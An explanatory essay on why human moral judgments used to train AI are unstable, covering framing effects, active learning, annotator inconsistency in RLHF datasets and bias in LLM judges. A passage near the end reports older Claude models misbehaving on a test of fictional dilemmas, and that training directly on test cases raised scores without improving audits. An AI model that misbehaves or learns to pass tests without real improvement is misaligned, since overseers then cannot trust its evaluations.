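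Suppose two developers each put Tversky and Kahneman's disease problem to 101 people, one describing the outcomes as lives saved and the other as deaths. Almost certainly, most people in the first group will choose the sure option and most in the second will choose the gamble. If each developer then asks a thousand more people, both will become more confident in their conflicting answers.

A more careful learner makes this mistake too. Instead of discarding rules, it can keep odds on them and adjust these after each answer. Suppose it starts with even odds between two rules and assumes that answers are right 85% of the time. Each answer then multiplies the odds in favor of the rule it fits by 0.85/0.15, or about 5.7. After one mistaken answer, the right rule still has a probability of 15%, and two good answers bring it back to 85%. This method handles random slips well. But if the system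 asks the person the same question five times in the same wording and treats the answers as independent, it will reach odds of more than 5,800 to 1 for whichever rule that wording favors, even though the five answers may contain hardly more information than one.

Using both wordings would reveal the conflict, but there may not be a single value for the system to recover.

### Choosing moral questions for simulated people

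These calculations treat the person's values as fixed. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2024), in *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*, used simulations to study what happens when they are not. In active learning, the system chooses its own questions. The simulated people compared pairs of cases, such as two kidney patients, by giving each feature a weight and adding up the scores. The researchers compared two active methods with a baseline that asked about random pairs. One active method chose the pair closest to its current estimate of the boundary between preferring one case and preferring the other. The other, a Bayesian method, chose the pair whose answer it estimated would be most informative. The researchers tested what each method had learned on 1,000 new pairs for each simulated person.

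In some simulations, the person's weights changed partway through. Some people began to rely on a single feature, some went from one feature to many, and others switched to entirely new weights. With five features, the Bayesian method often recovered well. For instance, when people began to use only their most important feature after ten questions, the method again beat random questions within about ten more. With ten features and a change after 20 or 30 questions, both active methods often did no better than random questions, and sometimes did worse, because they had chosen their earlier questions to learn about preferences the person no longer had.

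The Bayesian method still did better than asking random questions, even with a lot of noise, if people had fixed weights but sometimes made mistakes when two patients scored nearly the same. Its advantage mostly disappeared if people's weights varied randomly from one question to the next.

The Bayesian method probably copes with slips partly because, among the questions on which its rules disagree, it looks for those where each rule is confident of its answer. A perfectly reliable answer to an evenly balanced yes-or-no question carries one bit of information. An answer that is wrong 15% of the time carries about 0.39 bits, and one that is wrong 45% of the time carries less than 0.01. A system that ignores this difference may use all its questions on near-ties, where the answers carry little information.

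Keswani and colleagues also simulated people who decided by a rule outside the system's collection, such as someone who cares only whether a patient is over 50, not their exact age. When the mismatch was large, active and random questions did about equally well. The researchers suggest giving less weight to early answers if preferences are still settling, and allowing the system a wider range of rules. Both suggestions require some idea of what is wrong. With real people, a question can also cause preferences to change. The simulations leave out this danger because their changes came at a preset time, whichever questions the system had asked.

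### Values that form during the questioning

The same research group then interviewed 20 members of the American public for *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues, 2025). Participants imagined helping a hospital committee write rules for allocating kidneys. Each person said which features of a patient should matter, then explained their choice of patient in each of three pairs. Two of the pairs came from the experiments by Boerstler and colleagues, in which people had often changed their answers.

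Four of the 20 participants changed an opinion while they were explaining it. One had said that the hours a patient could work after the transplant should not matter, but when given an actual pair of patients to compare, began to use those hours as a sign of quality of life. Six participants expressed uncertainty or a lack of confidence, and some wanted to know more about the patients. Missing information can make answers unstable. If a description doesn't give the ages of a patient's children, someone may picture toddlers on Monday and teenagers on Thursday, and choose differently without changing her values.

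Half of the participants also used cutoffs or other rules that a simple weighted sum does not capture. One person cared whether a patient had any dependents, but not whether there were one or two. Others considered time on the waiting list only when it approached the five to ten years that patients typically survive on dialysis. A system that considered only weighted sums could not learn these rules, so it could mistake answers that follow a steady rule for inconsistent ones.

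Interviews with 20 people cannot establish how common any of this is. The interviewers also asked for reasons, which may have prompted some of the changes. This limits the study as a measure of opinions people already had, and developers face the same problem, because a disambiguation query may also lead people to think of something new.

The order of the questions can also change what a system learns. In the Göttingen trolley experiment, changing the order of the cases reversed the majority verdict on Switch. An active learner chooses each question based on earlier answers, so two systems could take the same woman through the same cases in different orders and learn different values from her. Her later answers might then fit the rule each system had learned, just as people's later prices in the noise experiments fitted an arbitrary first number. If she had no settled view beforehand, the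 questioning itself would have created the values that the systems attributed to her.

The answers people can choose from also matter. In 2018 Edmond Awad and colleagues published results from the Moral Machine, a website that had collected about 40 million decisions on whom a self-driving car should kill in an unavoidable accident. Every dilemma had two outcomes, such as the death of a child or of an elderly person, and visitors tended to spare the young. Other researchers have trained AI models on these answers to predict people's moral judgments.

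Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray objected in 2020 that the two-option format made people appear to prefer treating lives unequally. When they added the option of treating the two sides equally, most people chose it and wanted the car to ignore age, gender and social status. Both results could be accurate. Suppose 70 of 100 people want the car to ignore age but, when forced to choose, 50 of them spare the child and 20 spare the elderly person. The other 30 people spare the child in either survey. Support for sparing the child will then be 80% in the two-option survey and 30% in the three-option survey.

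Both formats have drawbacks. The two-option format can detect a slight leaning, and people who truly don't care which side the car spares should split evenly and cancel out. But a developer who used only the forced choices might turn a reluctant tiebreaker into a policy that most people reject. The third option, treating everyone equally, sounds fair and may attract people who have not considered what it would mean for a car that has to hit someone. Omitting it is similar to omitting the "don't know" button from a survey, except that this option expresses a substantive moral view.

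### The ratings that train chatbots

To train a chatbot with reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers ask annotators to rate or compare its responses, and seldom ask them about trolley problems. The developers then train a reward model to predict the ratings, and the chatbot learns to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. If the ratings depend on wording, the reward model may learn that dependence too.

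Ghafouri and colleagues looked for such problems in two existing sets of ratings. In one, PluriHarms, people rated how harmful requests to a chatbot were, from 0 to 100. Some requests meant the same thing in different words. When one person rated both versions, the ratings differed by more than 30 points 17% of the time. One annotator gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a request for a plan to manipulate boron levels while suppressing the automatic shutdown. The 17% figure comes from only three pairs of requests, and an annotator who knows little about reactors may not have realized that these two meant the same thing.

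The other dataset, PRISM, contains cases where someone rated the same response to the same prompt more than once. When the prompt was "Hello", one annotator gave the response "Hi there! How can I help you today?" ratings of 10, 50 and 100. The exchange isn't far-fetched, but perhaps the annotator had no view about how good a greeting should be, just as people asked about an invented law may have no view of it.

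Such errors need not cancel out. In PluriHarms, the less consistent half of the annotators rated requests about 13 points less harmful on average than the more consistent half did. Leaving out the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of requests. Ghafouri and colleagues take this as evidence that inconsistency biases the data toward permissiveness. But part of the pattern could come from the scale. Someone who rates every dangerous request close to 100 has little room to vary, and will look consistent for that reason alone. If so, leaving out inconsistent annotators could remove people with milder views along with careless ones. Ghafouri and colleagues say it is not yet known whether this filtering improves reward models trained on the data.

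Companies also use consistency to check whether annotators are working carefully. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) compares giving an annotator the same item twice with checking her answer against an expert's. In its mathematical analysis, repeating the item works better under a wide range of conditions, especially when opinion is evenly divided. A careful annotator may prefer a different response from the expert, so their disagreement is weak evidence about her effort. Comparing her answer with her own earlier one removes differences between people.

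The argument depends on careful annotators usually giving the same answer twice, which is doubtful for close comparisons. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people chose between two answers from an AI assistant that could draw on its memory of the user. Ten of them judged some pairs again three days later. They preferred the same answer in 68% of 75 comparisons, but in only 59% of the 29 where they had originally called one answer "slightly better". A company that withheld pay from inconsistent annotators would punish many honest ones and give the rest a reason to remember and repeat their answers.

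*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* tested AI models only on pairs where the person had a strong preference. This is reasonable, because it makes little sense to credit a model for predicting an answer that the person would not repeat. But such a test doesn't measure how the model handles close calls, which a deployed assistant will also have to handle.

### Language models as judges

Developers increasingly use language models as raters. A model doesn't get tired and may repeat its answers more reliably than a person does, but it may also keep repeating the same errors.

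*Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models* (2026) tested 82 models on a voting problem in which the individual's interests conflicted with the group's. One version emphasized the risk to the individual, and a logically equivalent version emphasized cooperation. The models chose one of the options 4.3% of the time in one version and 68.8% in the other. Each model answered each version 20 times, so a researcher who used only one version could have collected 1,640 answers without noticing that they depended on the wording.

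That experiment tested models as decision-makers. *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models* (Germani and Spitale, 2025) tested four models as evaluators of 4,800 statements on social, political and health topics. The models largely agreed with one another, and with themselves, when they did not know who had written a statement. This agreement broke down when the researchers attributed the same statements to another AI model or to a person of a particular nationality. Agreement between several judges is therefore weak evidence that their ratings are sound, since they may all have seen the same framing.

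Earlier ratings can also influence later ones, much as a starting number influences the prices people name. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) compares the scores models give a text when they have no background information, when they are told it is a revision, and when they see a record that includes its previous score. It concludes that prior scores make the evaluation less independent. When a system repeatedly revises a text and has it scored again, each new score may therefore partly reflect the last one.

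A model may reason from a false assumption in a question. *FramingQA* (2026) tests for this in law, medicine, finance and robotics, with questions that name either the correct answer or a wrong one. Researchers can also build tests where they know in advance which answers would be consistent. *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance* (2026) asks about the same act in a moral dilemma in both affirmed and negated form. A model that agrees both that someone should do something and that they should not has contradicted itself, whichever answer is right.

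Such tests are easier to run on models than on people, because a model can judge hundreds of versions without remembering the earlier ones. Passing them all would show only that the model is consistent. If it had learned from ratings that people gave under one wording, it might give that wording's answer to every version, even if another wording would have led people to a different answer.

### What developers can do

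The remedy depends on the kind of instability, so a developer first has to find out which kind is present. Repeating a question in the same words on another day shows how much a person's answers vary. Changing the wording and the cases that come before the question shows how much the answers depend on how it is asked. Neither test has to cover the whole dataset. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating a small share of the items, which would show which kinds of question need more care.

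If a person's answers vary at random around a clear tendency, it is usually enough to repeat the questions more often and use a learning method that tolerates noise. If the answers have drifted in one direction, an average would represent neither the old view nor the new one. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani and colleagues mention methods that give recent answers more weight. These suit someone who has thought further and changed her mind, but not someone who has grown tired. If answers depend on wording, the developer can show the person both versions and ask which answer she wants to keep. Payne and his colleagues recommend something similar in their building code. If she wants to keep both, as some participants in framing studies do, the system should record the conflict.

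Confidence ratings can help identify answers that may be unstable. People who thought one answer only slightly better were less likely to repeat their choice three days later, so a weak preference is a useful warning. A strong preference is a less reliable sign of stability, since the students in Hoeffler and Ariely's experiments became more confident after easy choices without becoming more consistent on hard ones.

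People should also be able to say that they don't know. Angluin and colleagues give a mathematical reason for this by comparing learners that sometimes receive wrong answers with learners that sometimes receive "I don't know" instead. In both settings, repeating a question gets the same response. Any collection of rules that can be learned efficiently despite wrong answers can also be learned efficiently despite "I don't know" answers. Whether the reverse holds was an open question in 1997, but they found a collection for which wrong answers can require vastly more queries than "I don't know" answers. However, their main methods assume that someone can inspect the system's whole rule and either approve it or point out a real mistake, and no one can do that reliably for a complete set of human values.

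In one version of their scheme, the final rule may classify the "I don't know" cases in any way. That is reasonable for a blur between a 5 and a 7, where the label makes no difference. It is less acceptable when two patients need the same kidney, because someone will get it and both patients have an interest in how the hospital decides. If people's answers remain evenly split, a lottery or a publicly agreed rule may be fairer than whatever the training process happens to produce.

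If the system keeps several plausible rules instead of settling on one, it can act when they all agree, and otherwise consult someone or choose an option that isn't seriously wrong under any of them. For the reactor request that one person rated both 100 and 0, refusing is a sensible precaution, because a mistaken refusal does little harm compared with helping a saboteur. But there isn't always a cautious option, since refusing to choose between kidney patients could waste the kidney. Most people in the interview study wanted significant human oversight of AI in such decisions. Oversight would make someone accountable, but that person's judgments may be as unstable as the answers that trained the system.

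The system may also need to ask many more questions. According to Taylor and colleagues, if it cannot assume that its collection of rules contains the right one, the number of labels it needs may grow exponentially with the number of features, even when all the rules are simple weighted sums. A system that asked about every doubtful case could exhaust the people it relied on, and tired people would presumably give less stable answers.

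### Teaching reasons

A system could need fewer verdicts if people also gave their reasons. When someone explains that she chose a patient because he has young children, the system learns something about how she would judge many other pairs. It can also check her assumption about the children's ages. In the interviews, explanations revealed cutoffs that would have been hard to detect from three choices. But explanations are still fallible evidence of how people decide, as the study with repeated kidney sessions showed.

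*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov et al., 2026) gives some evidence that reasons can help when training a model's own conduct. The experiments used older versions of Claude, a model made by Anthropic. Training a model to advise people facing ethical dilemmas reduced its own misbehavior on a test of fictional dilemmas to about zero, even though giving advice is quite different from facing a dilemma. Training on stories about AI systems that behave well also helped, as did training on documents about Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. Training directly on cases like those in the test improved the test scores but not the results of separate audits.

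This suggests that a developer may gain little from collecting more verdicts on the kind of edge case that appears in a test. A model can learn the right answers to those cases without learning anything that carries over to other cases, much as the Warsaw students seem to have learned verdicts on particular cases. But the experiments did not compare stable human answers with unstable ones, and the advice and documents still reflected someone's choice of values. If people disagree about those values, or would describe them differently next week, training with reasons may only spread one version of them more effectively.

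### The case for asking anyway

A system will still meet edge cases if its developer responds to these problems by training it only on clear cases. Its answers to the questions left out of training will then depend on accidents of the data or on the developer's assumptions. If nobody had asked about sunlit American tanks, the network would have classified them as Soviet, because it had learned to tell the tanks apart by brightness.

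People can easily answer many of the questions that would prevent such accidents. A system might have learned from its examples that a good assistant always does what the user asks, or that it does so unless someone else would get hurt. Both rules may fit thousands of ordinary requests, but only the second forbids helping a user poison a neighbor, and hardly anyone would hesitate over whether to help. The calculations about lost rules are no reason to avoid such questions, because if people answer wrongly 1% of the time or less, asking a few times makes a lasting mistake very unlikely.

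Even an unstable answer can be useful if the system records it as unstable. Suppose a hundred people judge a case several times under two wordings, and their answers stay close to an even split. The developer has learned that no verdict has broad and steady support. She can then have the system consult someone, or ask a legitimate body to set a rule, or at least tell users that the choice was hers. If she had asked each person once and trained on the majority, the majority's answer would have entered the data as a human value, indistinguishable from the judgment that poisoning a neighbor is wrong.
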